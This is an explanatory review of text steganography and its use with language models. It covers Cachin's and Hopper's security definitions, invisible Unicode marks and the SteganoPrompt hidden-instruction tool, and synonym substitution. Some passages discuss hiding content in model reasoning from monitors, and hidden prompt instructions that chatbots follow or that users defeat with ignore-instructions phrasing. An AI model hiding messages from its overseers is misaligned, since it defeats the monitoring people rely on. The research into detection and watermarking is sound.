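# Techniques for hiding messages in language model text outputs

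## What hiding a message in text involves

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that only the intended reader knows the message exists. Photographs, sound recordings and text can all carry hidden messages. Researchers call text with nothing hidden in it "cover text" and text that carries a hidden message "stegotext". *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, August 2026) covers 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 methods of detecting them. The largest earlier survey in its comparison, from 2021, covered 50 hiding methods.

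### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, and he will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything that looks like a code. Alice has to write a letter that looks ordinary but still lets Bob recover the plan. She and Bob may have agreed on a secret key before their arrest. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows their method but not the key.

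Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces the idea of hiding one message inside another to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. A transmitter sends encrypted messages to a receiver, and a third party, the host, holds a decryption key to check that each message contains only the agreed data. Simmons supposed that every message had two possible encryptions, both of which decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts the message, finds the agreed data and lets it pass. The receiver also looks at which of the two encryptions arrived and so learns one extra bit, 0 or 1. Most methods for text likewise encode the hidden message in the sender's choice between wordings that would all pass as normal.

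Encryption alone would not help Alice, because it hides what a message says but not that the message is secret, and the warden only needs to detect that. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that every normal message is a string of bits with an even number of ones. Alice encrypts a single bit, writes it over the first bit of such a string, and then adjusts the last bit so that the number of ones is odd. Nobody without the key can learn her bit, and the change is tiny in a long string, but the warden can catch her every time by counting the ones.

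Watermarking uses many of the same techniques for a different purpose. A watermark shows where a text or picture came from, and its existence can be public, as with SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark for the output of language models. The opponent here tries to remove the mark without spoiling the text. Cachin also distinguishes fingerprinting, in which the seller puts a different mark in each copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to its buyer.

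### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, at a time. A large model typically has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025). At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

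Suppose that after the words "The weather today is" a model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.6, "cold" 0.3 and "wet" 0.1. (A real model would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens.) To sample from this distribution, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "sunny" if the number is below 0.6, "cold" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "wet" if it is above 0.9. Over a thousand runs, it will write "sunny" about 600 times.

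Someone who reads just one of those sentences cannot tell whether chance picked the word. Steganography uses this fact. The sender can replace the random number with the bits of a secret message, and a receiver who has the same model and prompt can work backwards from the word to the bits.

How many bits fit depends on how much real choice the distribution offers, and entropy measures this. To compute it, multiply each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and add up the results:

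H = 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits

Three equally likely words would give 1.58 bits. If "sunny" had a probability of 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each, the entropy would be only 0.16 bits, so the sentence could hide almost nothing. Entropy is the upper limit on how much a sender can hide while keeping the probabilities exactly the same. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a scheme that approaches this limit as the blocks of text grow longer.

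### Editing a text or generating one

Before language models could write fluently, most methods altered an existing text, such as by replacing "cold" with "chilly". A text has a limited number of places where a change will go unnoticed, so these methods can hide only a few bits. A warden who finds the original can also compare the two versions. Yan and colleagues add that these methods have no proof of security.

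A sender who generates the text doesn't need an existing text to alter. She starts with a prompt and can hide part of the message in any token the model writes. The extra requirements fall mostly on the receiver, who in most published methods needs the same prompt and the same model, with access to its probabilities.

### Capacity, robustness and detectability

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) mentions an old trick of writing love letters in which the first characters of the sentences spell out a secret.

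Capacity is the number of hidden bits a text carries. One letter out of 26 carries at most 4.7 bits, so the love letter, with one hidden letter per sentence, carries at most about 0.24 bits per word if its sentences average 20 words. For language models, capacity is usually measured in bits per token. Some models and prompts allow more choice than others, so researchers also report the hidden bits as a share of the available entropy. A sender who hides one bit in the choice between "sunny", "cold" and "wet" uses 77 percent of the 1.30 bits of entropy available.

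Robustness is how well the message survives changes to the text. Hopper and colleagues recount that postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random to break up any hidden message. If the love letter spells NIGHT and the censor strikes out the fourth sentence, Bob reads NIGT and can probably guess the rest. If the censor has the letter translated, the whole message is lost. Robustness is usually measured by the share of messages that the receiver extracts wrongly. A claim of robustness always needs a limit on what the warden may do, because a warden with complete freedom can discard every letter and write an innocent one in its place.

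Detectability is how well an observer without the key can tell stegotext from cover text. The love letter is easy to detect because it has no key, and any warden who thinks of reading down the first letters will find the message. Researchers usually measure detectability by training a classifier on a mixture of stegotext and cover text. If the two are equally common, 50 percent accuracy is no better than chance.

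### Two definitions of security

Even if a classifier fails to detect a hidden message, someone may later build one that succeeds. Two definitions of security therefore try to account for all possible observers at once.

The older one is Cachin's, first presented in 1998. It treats the warden as a statistician who must decide which of two distributions a message came from: P_C, the distribution of cover text, or P_S, the distribution of stegotext. Security depends on how far apart these are, measured by KL divergence (also called relative entropy):

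D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) × log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts x. The system is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. In the second case the two distributions are identical, so reading the text does not help the warden detect a hidden message.

Cachin also gives a simple way to hide one bit. In the weather sentence, Alice splits the possible words into two groups whose probabilities are as nearly equal as possible: "sunny" (0.6) in one, and "cold" and "wet" (0.4 together) in the other. She flips her message bit if a random key bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the key bit is 0, so the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She writes "sunny" for 0, and for 1 she randomly draws "cold" or "wet" in their usual proportion of three to one. The table shows how this changes the probabilities, next to a scheme that hides more by using all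 three words equally often.

| | Model's own sampling | One-bit scheme | Three words equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Hidden bits per word | 0 | 1 | 1.58 |
| KL divergence from the model (bits) | 0 | 0.029 | 0.29 |

The higher-capacity scheme carries 1.58 bits, which is more than the 1.30 bits of entropy. The excess, about 0.29 bits, equals the divergence.

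A divergence of 0.029 bits is harmless for a single sentence, but divergence adds up over independent messages. Cachin proves that if the divergence is ε bits, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−ε). For one sentence, that minimum is 98 percent. After 100 such sentences, the divergence reaches 2.9 bits and the minimum drops to 13 percent. More generally, if the warden tolerates a fixed rate of false accusations, his chance of missing the hidden messages can shrink exponentially as their number grows.

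Cachin's warden has unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues asked only for security against a warden who has to finish his computation in a reasonable time, which is the standard that most modern cryptography uses. They define it through a game:

1. The warden draws as many samples of normal text as he likes.
2. He submits messages of his own choosing to a black box. The box either hides them in text, using a key he does not know, or ignores them and returns normal text of the same length.
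3. He says which kind of box it was.

The warden's advantage is the absolute difference between the probability that he says "stegotext" when the box hides messages and the probability that he says it when the box does not. The system is secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible, meaning that it falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows.

The one-bit weather scheme fails this test. A warden who says "stegotext" whenever the word is not "sunny" labels 50 percent of the stegotexts correctly and mislabels 40 percent of the normal sentences. This gives him an advantage of 0.1 from one word, which he can push towards 1 with more queries. A system can pass even if its output differs from normal text, as long as detecting the difference would take an infeasible amount of computation. Hopper and colleagues prove that such systems exist if and only if one-way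 functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Their constructions use rejection sampling, drawing candidate texts until one encodes the right bit.

### What counts as normal text

Both definitions compare stegotext with normal text, so somebody has to supply the normal text, and the results depend heavily on what they supply. Cachin gives the example of a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message itself. The encrypted message looks exactly like a string of random bits, so the one-time pad is perfectly secure steganography by his definition if random bits are normal traffic, although no warden would let prisoners send them to each other.

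In Hopper and colleagues' version, the sender can sample normal text at will from a source, and they warn that their proofs assume a perfect source. A person acting as the source may be unable to produce independent samples on demand, and a real warden would exploit that. In the later journal version of the paper, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford show that secure steganography requires the ability to sample normal text.

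A language model seems well suited as a source because it can generate as many samples as needed and compute the probability of each. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* still criticises the formal models for assuming, unrealistically, that anyone can put an exact number on the plausibility of every possible text. Because a model's probabilities describe its own output, a proof of zero divergence shows that the stegotext matches what the model ordinarily writes. As Yan and colleagues point out, this does not guarantee that human readers will take it for ordinary text.

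The weather sentence shows how large the gap could be. If letter writers in a rainy town use "sunny" 20 percent of the time, "cold" 30 percent and "wet" 50 percent, stegotext that matches the model perfectly would still differ from their letters by 0.84 bits, as would innocent text from the same model. A warden who notices the difference learns only that a machine wrote the letter, though in a prison that might be enough to arouse suspicion.

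The difficulty is worse when the text is a model's own reasoning, which some models write out before they answer. Developers want to know whether this reasoning can conceal anything from the people or programs that monitor it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that the classical definitions cannot be applied here, because the comparison requires a sample of clean reasoning, and collecting one requires already knowing which reasoning is clean. Normal reasoning also varies a good deal between models and training procedures, so a baseline taken from one model may not fit another.

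## Invisible characters and spacing: the SteganoPrompt tool

A sender can hide a message without changing any words, by altering the spacing or the codes that a computer stores for each character. The idea began on paper, before language models existed. The oldest article that Yan and colleagues cite on hiding messages in spacing is *Electronic Marking and Identification Techniques to Discourage Document Copying*, which Brassil and colleagues published in 1995. Their method shifts lines of text slightly up or down, or words slightly left or right, so that each copy has its own pattern. If a publisher shifts each of 20 lines on a page either up or down, the page carries 20 bits, enough to tell more than a million copies apart.

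A language model writes a sequence of characters and leaves the layout to other software, so it can vary the characters but can't shift lines. The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, called its code point. People usually write code points in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+", so an ordinary space is U+0020. Unicode contains many characters that look alike and some that are invisible, so two texts can look identical but contain different code points.

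### Spaces, letters and tags

The crudest method uses only ordinary spaces. The sender types one space after a full stop for 0 and two for 1, or leaves an extra space at the end of a line. A text of 25 sentences has 24 gaps, so it carries 24 bits, or about three letters.

Unicode also has alternative spaces for typesetting, such as the thin space, U+2009. The worked example in *Innamark* (2025) replaces ordinary spaces in a Latin filler text with these characters, and starts the message again if there is room left. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method. It uses four alternative spaces, so each replacement carries two bits and four replacements carry one byte.

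Zero-width characters take up no room. Raz and colleagues insert them between visible characters, again choosing from four, and spread them evenly through the text. Their third method replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same in common fonts. A Latin letter stands for 0 and its Cyrillic double for 1. All five letters of "peace" have doubles, so the word can carry five bits. To hide 10110, the sender replaces the p, the a and the c. An ordinary search for "peace" would then miss the word.

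The Tags block, U+E0000 to U+E007F, contains an invisible counterpart for every character on an English keyboard. Unicode has deprecated it and almost no font draws its characters. The sender converts a character by adding hexadecimal E0000 to its code point. "Hi!" consists of U+0048, U+0069 and U+0021, so the hidden version is U+E0048, U+E0069 and U+E0021. The receiver subtracts E0000 from each to get "Hi!" back.

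These methods can hide far more than the love letter from the previous section, which carried at most 0.24 bits per word. Alternative spaces carry 2 bits each, so a 500-word text, with about 500 spaces, can hide about 1,000 bits. (Raz and colleagues give 0.5 bits per space in one comparison, but their encoding rule and capacity formula both give 2.) Look-alike letters can hide a similar amount, since 35 to 40 percent of the characters in English prose have a look-alike among the 18 pairs that Raz and colleagues use. Zero-width and tag characters have practically no limit, because the sender can insert any number of them in one place. The word "Hello" could carry a hidden novel of 600,000 characters, although the file would grow to about 2.4 megabytes.

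### What the model has to write

A model can write one of these marks only if its tokens can form the character. Single and double spaces are easy to produce, and any model that writes Russian can write Cyrillic letters. A rarer character may have no token of its own, but many models, including GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, have tokens for single bytes and can build any character from them. In UTF-8, the usual format for storing text, a thin space takes three bytes and a tag character takes four, so a model might have to write four byte tokens in the right order to hide one letter.

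Language models sometimes produce unusual characters by accident. In one of Raz and colleagues' tests, 2 of 100 texts generated with GPT-2 contained stray characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation, and these interfered with extracting the hidden identifier. In ordinary English prose, however, a model gives almost no probability to zero-width or tag characters. They therefore add almost no entropy to the next-token distribution, and a message written in them makes the output very unlike the model's normal text.

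A program can also add the characters after the model has finished writing, which is easier and requires no special ability from the model.

### SteganoPrompt marks the question

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, put tag characters into prompts instead of outputs. Their free web tool, SteganoPrompt, is for teachers who want to know whether a student pasted an assignment into a chatbot and handed in the reply unchanged. Yousefi presented it in Malmö at the 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, according to the team's own summary on The Good Men Project. It works as follows:

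1. The teacher pastes the assignment into the tool, which converts an instruction into tag characters and adds it, by default at the end.
2. The student copies the assignment into a chatbot, and the invisible instruction goes with it.
3. The chatbot reads the instruction and, if it complies, ends its reply with the line "SteganoPrompt-OK-2026".
4. The teacher searches the submitted work for that line.

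The line in the reply is visible, and only the instruction in the prompt is hidden. The instruction also tells the chatbot to open with a reminder that students should write in their own words and disclose any help from AI. Teachers can add to this reminder but cannot turn it off. Aiersilan and colleagues advise them to announce in the syllabus that they may check submissions, and to treat a match as a reason to talk with the student. A match shows that a chatbot read the assignment, but a missing match doesn't rule out chatbot use, since the student may have retyped the question.

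The scheme has no key, so anyone who thinks of looking can decode the instruction. The researchers plan to add a cryptographic code that ties the mark to a particular course and term. That would let a teacher check where a mark came from, but it wouldn't make the mark harder to find. Only the company running a model can add watermarks in word choice, so SteganoPrompt has the advantage that a teacher can use it without the company's help.

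Results varied by chatbot. By 31 July 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues had tested 13 configurations from eight model families, running each of four assignments three times per configuration. The closing line appeared in all 12 trials for Claude 3 to 4, the GPT-4 models, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and the largest Qwen3 model. It appeared in fewer than half for DeepSeek V3 and Mistral's Codestral, and never for the GPT-5 series, Mistral's Large and Medium models, Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen2.5-72B. These ratings draw on vendor announcements and security researchers' reports as well as the trials.

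The failures have different causes. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI deletes tag characters before they reach GPT-5. In the Llama and larger Mistral models, the tag characters are lost when text is converted into tokens. Qwen2.5-72B received the whole instruction but never acted on it. Claude's behaviour has since changed. In a separate check, Claude Opus 5 read the instruction, did not follow it and told the user it was there.

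A student who suspects a hidden instruction can also defeat it with one sentence. On 5 August 2026, the researchers tested three ways of telling a chatbot to ignore instructions inside the pasted text, using Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The closing line appeared in 4 of 51 trials, compared with all 18 trials without a warning. Asking for an answer without preamble or closing lines worked every time on Gemini 3.6 Flash, in one of six trials on Grok 4.5 and never on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Announcing the policy therefore works against detection, because it gives students a reason to be suspicious. Aiersilan and colleagues accept this because they expect an announced policy to deter more copying than a secret trap would catch, but they did not run a classroom trial.

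In one test, the researchers asked each chatbot to restate the assignment and then pasted the restatement into a new session. None of the 18 restatements contained tag characters, so a model that reads these characters does not automatically copy them into its output. A model or a program could still insert them deliberately.

Most software did preserve the hidden text. Aiersilan and colleagues sent a 256-byte payload through 17 file formats, programs and platforms. In 15 of them, it came back without a single changed bit in at least 95 percent of trials:

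- plain text, Markdown, HTML, JSON and PDF
- Microsoft Word and Google Docs
- Gmail, Outlook, Notion, Slack and Discord
- the learning platforms Canvas, Blackboard and Moodle

Posts on X and some iPhone versions of Apple Notes lost or corrupted the hidden message in most trials. The researchers don't say how many trials they ran for each.

### Which clean-up removes which mark

Raz and colleagues, at New York University, studied marked documents for another reason. They propose that an organisation hide a 16-byte identifier in its confidential files, so that a filter at an AI company can recognise and block them when somebody uploads one. To make the identifier last, they embed it in several layers: alternative spaces, zero-width characters, look-alike letters, and text that GPT-2 generates so that its choice of tokens spells out the identifier. They sort the damage that a text may suffer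 on the way into four classes:

- **Ordinary handling:** copying and pasting, re-wrapping lines, curling the quotation marks and deleting spaces at the ends of lines.
- **Standard sanitisation:** general tidying by websites and other software that isn't looking for hidden messages.
- **Targeted removal:** deletion or conversion of suspicious characters by somebody who expects a hidden message.
- **Rewriting:** removal of punctuation and capitals, or a paraphrase by another language model.

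They applied each step separately to 100 texts per method. The table gives the percentage of texts from which they could still recover the identifier.

| Clean-up step | Alternative spaces | Zero-width characters | Look-alike letters | GPT-2's token choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step of ordinary handling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unicode normalisation (NFKC) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collapsing whitespace | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
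| Deleting format characters | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Deleting zero-width characters | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Converting look-alikes to Latin | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Deleting everything outside ASCII | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Removing punctuation and capitals | 100 | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NFKC is a standard procedure that replaces variants of a character with the basic form. It turns a thin space into an ordinary one but leaves Cyrillic letters alone, because they belong to a real alphabet. "Format characters" is Unicode's category for invisible characters that control how text behaves. It includes tag characters, so stripping format characters should remove them too, although Raz and colleagues did not test any. Aiersilan and colleagues point out that a single line of code can delete the whole Tags range. Double spaces disappear when software collapses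 whitespace, and extra spaces at the ends of lines disappear even in ordinary handling.

The results are nearly all 0 or 100 because each step treats every character of a given type the same way. Repeating the identifier in the same type of character only helps if somebody copies part of the document. It doesn't protect against clean-up, which removes all the copies together.

### How an extra layer lost the message

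Combining different kinds of mark does help, provided they don't interfere with each other. Raz and colleagues took text in which GPT-2's token choices carried the identifier and added zero-width characters and look-alike letters. They ran all the targeted steps on it, deleting zero-width characters, converting look-alikes to Latin and then deleting everything outside ASCII. They recovered the identifier from 97 percent of the texts. When they also added alternative spaces to the text, recovery fell to 0 percent.

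The extra layer had replaced roughly the first 72 ordinary spaces in each text, the number the identifier needs, so deleting the layer ran those words together, turning "The cat sat" into "Thecatsat". To read the identifier from GPT-2's token choices, the receiver has to divide the text into exactly the tokens that GPT-2 wrote, which is impossible without those spaces. Zero-width characters don't cause this problem, because deleting them restores the original text.

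More cleaning could make the message recoverable again. When standard sanitisation came before the targeted steps, NFKC turned the alternative spaces back into ordinary ones, and recovery rose from 0 to 96 percent. The 97 percent for the safer combination probably depends on the order too, because the simulated attacker converted Cyrillic letters to Latin before deleting everything outside ASCII. An attacker who skipped the conversion would delete letters from words, and the token choices would presumably become unreadable again.

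### Do the marks survive copy and paste?

Yan and colleagues say that hiding methods based on format are fragile under copying and pasting, but Raz and colleagues recovered every identifier after copying and pasting the text. They disagree partly because Yan and colleagues count font colours and shifted lines as format, and these vanish when somebody pastes the text as plain text. Invisible characters and look-alike letters are part of the text itself, so they are copied with it and remain until a program removes them.

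The evidence is also uneven. Raz and colleagues simulated copying and pasting, and acknowledge that real software may behave differently. Aiersilan and colleagues used real software but tested only tag characters. Their result of 15 out of 17 is good evidence that tags survive in most office and messaging programs. It is plausible that alternative spaces, zero-width characters and look-alike letters survive too, but the evidence for this comes from the simulation. Whichever characters are used, a payload in one spot is easy to leave behind. SteganoPrompt puts its instruction at the end by default, so a student who stops copying one sentence early will probably not copy it.

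### Finding the characters

The marks are well hidden only from people reading the text on a screen. The sentence "Describe photosynthesis." has 24 characters and takes up 24 bytes. With a hidden "Hi!" at the end, it has 27 characters and takes up 36 bytes, and the bytes of every tag character begin with F3 A0. A program that lists every character outside ASCII will find the addition immediately, even if the message was encrypted first. This is as easy as counting the ones in Cachin's example. Raz and colleagues rely on attackers having too many files to examine or clean each one carefully, and do not claim that their marks would withstand a targeted test.

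A scan can raise false alarms, because most of these characters have legitimate uses. Persian spelling and many emoji need zero-width characters, French typesetting uses narrow spaces before some punctuation marks, and the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. Deleting everything outside ASCII would also destroy any text in Russian or Chinese. Looking for characters that don't fit their context, such as a Cyrillic letter inside an English word, is safer. Such a scan misses double spaces because they are ordinary ASCII, but a simple count or a statistical detector reveals them.

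### Markdown choices

Markdown, the plain-text notation chatbots usually use for formatting, can also hide messages, but it has much less room for them and the markers are more visible. A list item can start with a hyphen, an asterisk or a plus sign, and all three normally appear as the same round bullet. Two asterisks or two underscores on each side of a phrase make it bold. Two spaces or a backslash at the end of a line force a line break.

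Choosing between three bullet markers gives 1.58 bits, but only once per list, because changing the marker starts a new list. Choosing between the two ways of writing bold gives one bit per phrase. An answer with two lists and five bold phrases could carry 2 × 1.58 + 5 ≈ 8.2 bits, or about one letter. To reach that capacity, the sender would have to use all the options equally often, which would look strange if the model usually uses the same ones. If it starts 98 percent of its lists with hyphens and 1 percent with each of the other markers, the entropy is only 0.16 bits per list.

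Any chatbot can write these symbols, and they survive the removal of non-ASCII characters. They disappear when someone copies the formatted answer, because the software has already turned them into bullets and bold type. The sender can instead vary the visible formatting, such as whether a phrase is bold or where a paragraph breaks. Those choices survive if the formatting does, but anyone comparing several answers may notice the pattern.

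## Synonym substitution: Chang and Clark's system

A message hidden in the choice of words survives the removal of invisible characters. The sender finds slots, places in a text where any of several words would work, and fills each one with the word that stands for the next part of the message. A slot with 2^k interchangeable words carries k bits.

The sentence "We will finish the charitable project soon" extends an example from Chang and Clark's *Practical Linguistic Steganography using Contextual Synonym Substitution* (2014). The sender and receiver share a dictionary that lists synonyms alphabetically and numbers them in binary.

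| Original word | Choices and their codes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| finish | complete 0, finish 1 | 1 |
| project | labor 00, project 01, task 10, undertaking 11 | 2 |
| soon | shortly 0, soon 1 | 1 |

The slots allow 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 different sentences, so together they carry 4 bits. To hide 0110, the sender splits it into 0, 11 and 0 and writes "We will complete the charitable undertaking shortly." The receiver looks up the codes for the three words and doesn't need the original sentence.

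The sender can make fewer changes by giving up some capacity. If "labor" and "task" both stand for 0, and "project" and "undertaking" both stand for 1, the slot carries one bit instead of two. With a random message, she has to replace "project" half the time instead of three quarters of the time.

Winstein's *Lexical Steganography* (1998) presented Tyrannosaurus Lex, or T-Lex, which Chang and Clark describe as the first system of this kind. The program takes its synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words by meaning, and its synonym sets contain 2.56 words on average. Real sets rarely contain exactly two or four words, so coding each slot separately wastes some of the available choices. T-Lex wastes fewer by treating several slots as the digits of one number. For example, two slots with three words each carry one bit apiece if the sender codes them separately,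 but together they have nine combinations, enough for three bits.

### Checking that a synonym fits

Words that WordNet lists as synonyms often can't replace each other. "Bridge" and "span" share a meaning, but "bridge" can't replace "span" in "engineers rank suspension bridges by the length of their main span." T-Lex doesn't check for this. Chang and Clark, at the University of Cambridge, added a check in a system they first published in 2010.

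Their check uses Google's counts of word sequences, called n-grams, in more than a trillion words of English web text. For each candidate word, the program looks up every sequence of two to five words that would contain it in the new sentence. It adds up the counts for each length and then adds the logarithms of the four totals:

Count(w) = ln f₂ + ln f₃ + ln f₄ + ln f₅

Here f₂ is the total for two-word sequences, f₃ for three-word sequences and so on, and the logarithm of zero counts as zero. Chang and Clark test "clever" as a replacement for "bright" in "He was bright and independent and proud":

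| Length of sequence | Total count | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words, such as "was clever" | 302,492 | 12.6 |
| 3 words, such as "clever and independent" | 8,072 | 9.0 |
| 4 words, such as "He was clever and" | 343 | 5.8 |
| 5 words | 0 | 0 |

The sum is about 27.5. The program divides this by the highest sum among the candidates. If the highest is 30, "clever" scores 0.92 and passes a threshold of 0.9. The program uses the best candidate for comparison rather than the original word because the receiver must repeat the calculation without knowing the original.

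Common short sequences can inflate a word's score in the check. Replacing "eve" with "even" in "on the eve of the wedding" still scores 0.74, because "the even" and "even of" are both frequent. Chang and Clark also tested the check on sentences for which people had suggested replacement words. About 70 percent of the nouns it accepted were among those suggestions, compared with 55 percent if the program accepted every candidate. A threshold of 0.9 raised the figure for nouns to almost 90 percent but rejected many usable synonyms.

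### Giving each word a single code

Many words belong to more than one set of synonyms. WordNet lists "marry" both in the sense of taking a spouse and in the sense of performing the ceremony. If the program numbers each set alphabetically, leaving out phrases such as "get married", "marry" gets two codes:

- **Taking a spouse:** conjoin 00, espouse 01, marry 10, wed 11
- **Performing the ceremony:** marry 00, splice 01, tie 10, wed 11

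A receiver who reads "marry" can't tell whether the sender meant 10 or 00. T-Lex avoids the problem by using only synonyms that appear in all the same sets, which leaves about 30 percent of WordNet. In 2004, Igor Bolshakov instead merged all overlapping sets. This keeps more words but can group words that are barely related. For example, a chain of shared synonyms puts "conjoin" in the same set as "draw".

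Chang and Clark draw the overlapping sets as a graph, with a point for each word and a line between every two synonyms. Each word has one code for all its senses. The sender may replace a word only with one of its direct synonyms, but the receiver can look up any word's code without knowing which word it replaced. The table shows one valid set of codes for a small graph that contains the two senses of "marry" and a third set in which "tie" and "draw" both mean to finish a game level.

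| Word | Direct synonyms | Code |
|---|---|---|
| conjoin | espouse, marry, wed | 00 |
| espouse | conjoin, marry, wed | 01 |
| marry | conjoin, espouse, splice, tie, wed | 10 |
| wed | conjoin, espouse, marry, splice, tie | 11 |
| splice | marry, tie, wed | 00 |
| tie | draw, marry, splice, wed | 0 |
| draw | tie | 1 |

The sender hides 11 in "The minister will marry us on Sunday" by replacing "marry" with "wed", and the receiver reads 11 from "wed" whichever sense of the word he has in mind. "Conjoin" and "splice" can share the code 00 because they aren't synonyms of each other and each has synonyms that carry the other codes needed.

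The short codes are needed because "draw" has only one synonym, "tie". A sender who starts from "draw" can choose between two words, so she can hide only one bit. If "tie" had a two-bit code such as 01, she would be stuck whenever the message continued with 00. Shortening the code of "tie" to 0 and giving "draw" the code 1 lets her hide the next bit whatever it is. However, "tie" now carries only one bit when it could have carried two.

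The program assigns codes only after the n-gram check has removed words that don't fit the sentence. For example, Chang and Clark hide the bit 1 in "it is a shame that we could not reach the next stage". Both "pity" and "disgrace" have the code 1, so the program replaces "shame" with "pity", which scores 0.97, while "disgrace" scores 0.84. The key consists of the score threshold and the program's random choices when it assigns codes.

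### Naturalness and payload

Chang and Clark took 60 sentences from the BBC blog of the journalist Robert Peston and asked 30 native English speakers to rate them from 1, "Poor English", to 4, "Perfect English". Each judge saw a sentence in only one of three versions. The originals averaged 3.67, the system's sentences 3.33, and sentences with the same number of random WordNet substitutions 2.82. In one random version, smaller businesses "don't birth that chance". The test was harder than normal use in one respect, because the program always chose the lowest-scoring synonym that passed the check.

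The judges rated how natural each sentence sounded, not whether it kept its meaning or suited the rest of the article. In a longer sample, with 24 substitutions and a slightly lower threshold, the system replaced "internal" with "national" in a description of a press spokesperson. It also turned "they were of wider interest" into "they cost of wider interest", a mistake a careful reader would notice.

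The system made about two substitutions per sentence, each encoding at least one bit. Earlier synonym systems encoded 0.67 bits per sentence. Even at two bits per sentence, hiding the 12 characters of "Meet at noon" (96 bits) requires 48 sentences.

Peston's sentences may allow more substitutions than usual, since one of them has 54 words and received four. Chang and Clark also ran the system on 1,000 extracts from the British National Corpus, each about 20,000 bytes long, and it replaced 152,268 words. At six bytes per word, that is one substitution for every 22 words, or roughly 0.05 bits per word if each substitution carries one bit. A 20-word sentence would then carry about 0.9 bits.

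Chang and Clark assume that the warden reads the letters but doesn't change them. Under the simple dictionary code, an editor who changes "undertaking" back to "project" corrupts only that slot, but one who deletes "shortly" removes a slot and shifts every later bit. The n-gram check makes the message more fragile because each word's score depends on its neighbours. Changing a word that carries no hidden bits can push a nearby synonym below the threshold and alter the codes.

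### Rare synonyms become too common

Substitution also leaves a statistical trace. The simple code uses all the synonyms equally often, as the weather scheme did with its three words, even though writers prefer some synonyms to others. If writers choose "undertaking" only 1 percent of the time, the two-bit code uses it 25 percent of the time.

A Huffman code reduces the distortion by giving common words short codes and rare words long ones. In an example from Chang and Clark, "project" gets the code 0, "task" 10, "labor" 110 and "undertaking" 111. A random message starts with 0 half the time, so "project" appears half the time. The last two rows of the table follow from the percentages above them.

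| | Normal use | Two-bit code | Huffman code |
|---|---|---|---|
| project | 69% | 25% | 50% |
| task | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| labor | 5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| undertaking | 1% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Hidden bits per slot | 0 | 2 | 1.75 |
| KL divergence from normal use (bits) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

The Huffman code reduces capacity by an eighth and divergence by about three quarters, but "undertaking" still appears more than twelve times as often as it should.

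Taskiran, Topkara and colleagues published the first statistical attack on such a system, T-Lex, in their 2006 paper *Attacks on Lexical Natural Language Steganography Systems*. To show what goes wrong, they hid a short message in *Pride and Prejudice*. "Soon afterwards dispatched" became "soon subsequently dispatched", and "say nothing of the bad" became "say nada of the bad". The first is awkward English, and the second uses a word Jane Austen never would have.

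For the attack, they collected 40,000 sentences of Reuters news. They trained simple language models, which estimate the probability of each word from the two before it, on normal sentences and on sentences modified by T-Lex. A classifier used the models' output to decide whether a sentence was normal. It correctly identified 84.9 percent of the modified sentences, but its precision on isolated sentences was low, meaning that many of the sentences it flagged were unmodified.

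Low precision matters most when hidden messages are rare. Suppose a warden reads 1,000 sentences, 100 of them modified, and the classifier also flags 30 percent of normal sentences, a rate invented for this example. It would correctly flag about 85 modified sentences and wrongly flag 270 normal ones. A long letter gives the warden more evidence than a single sentence because he can count how many of its sentences the classifier flags.

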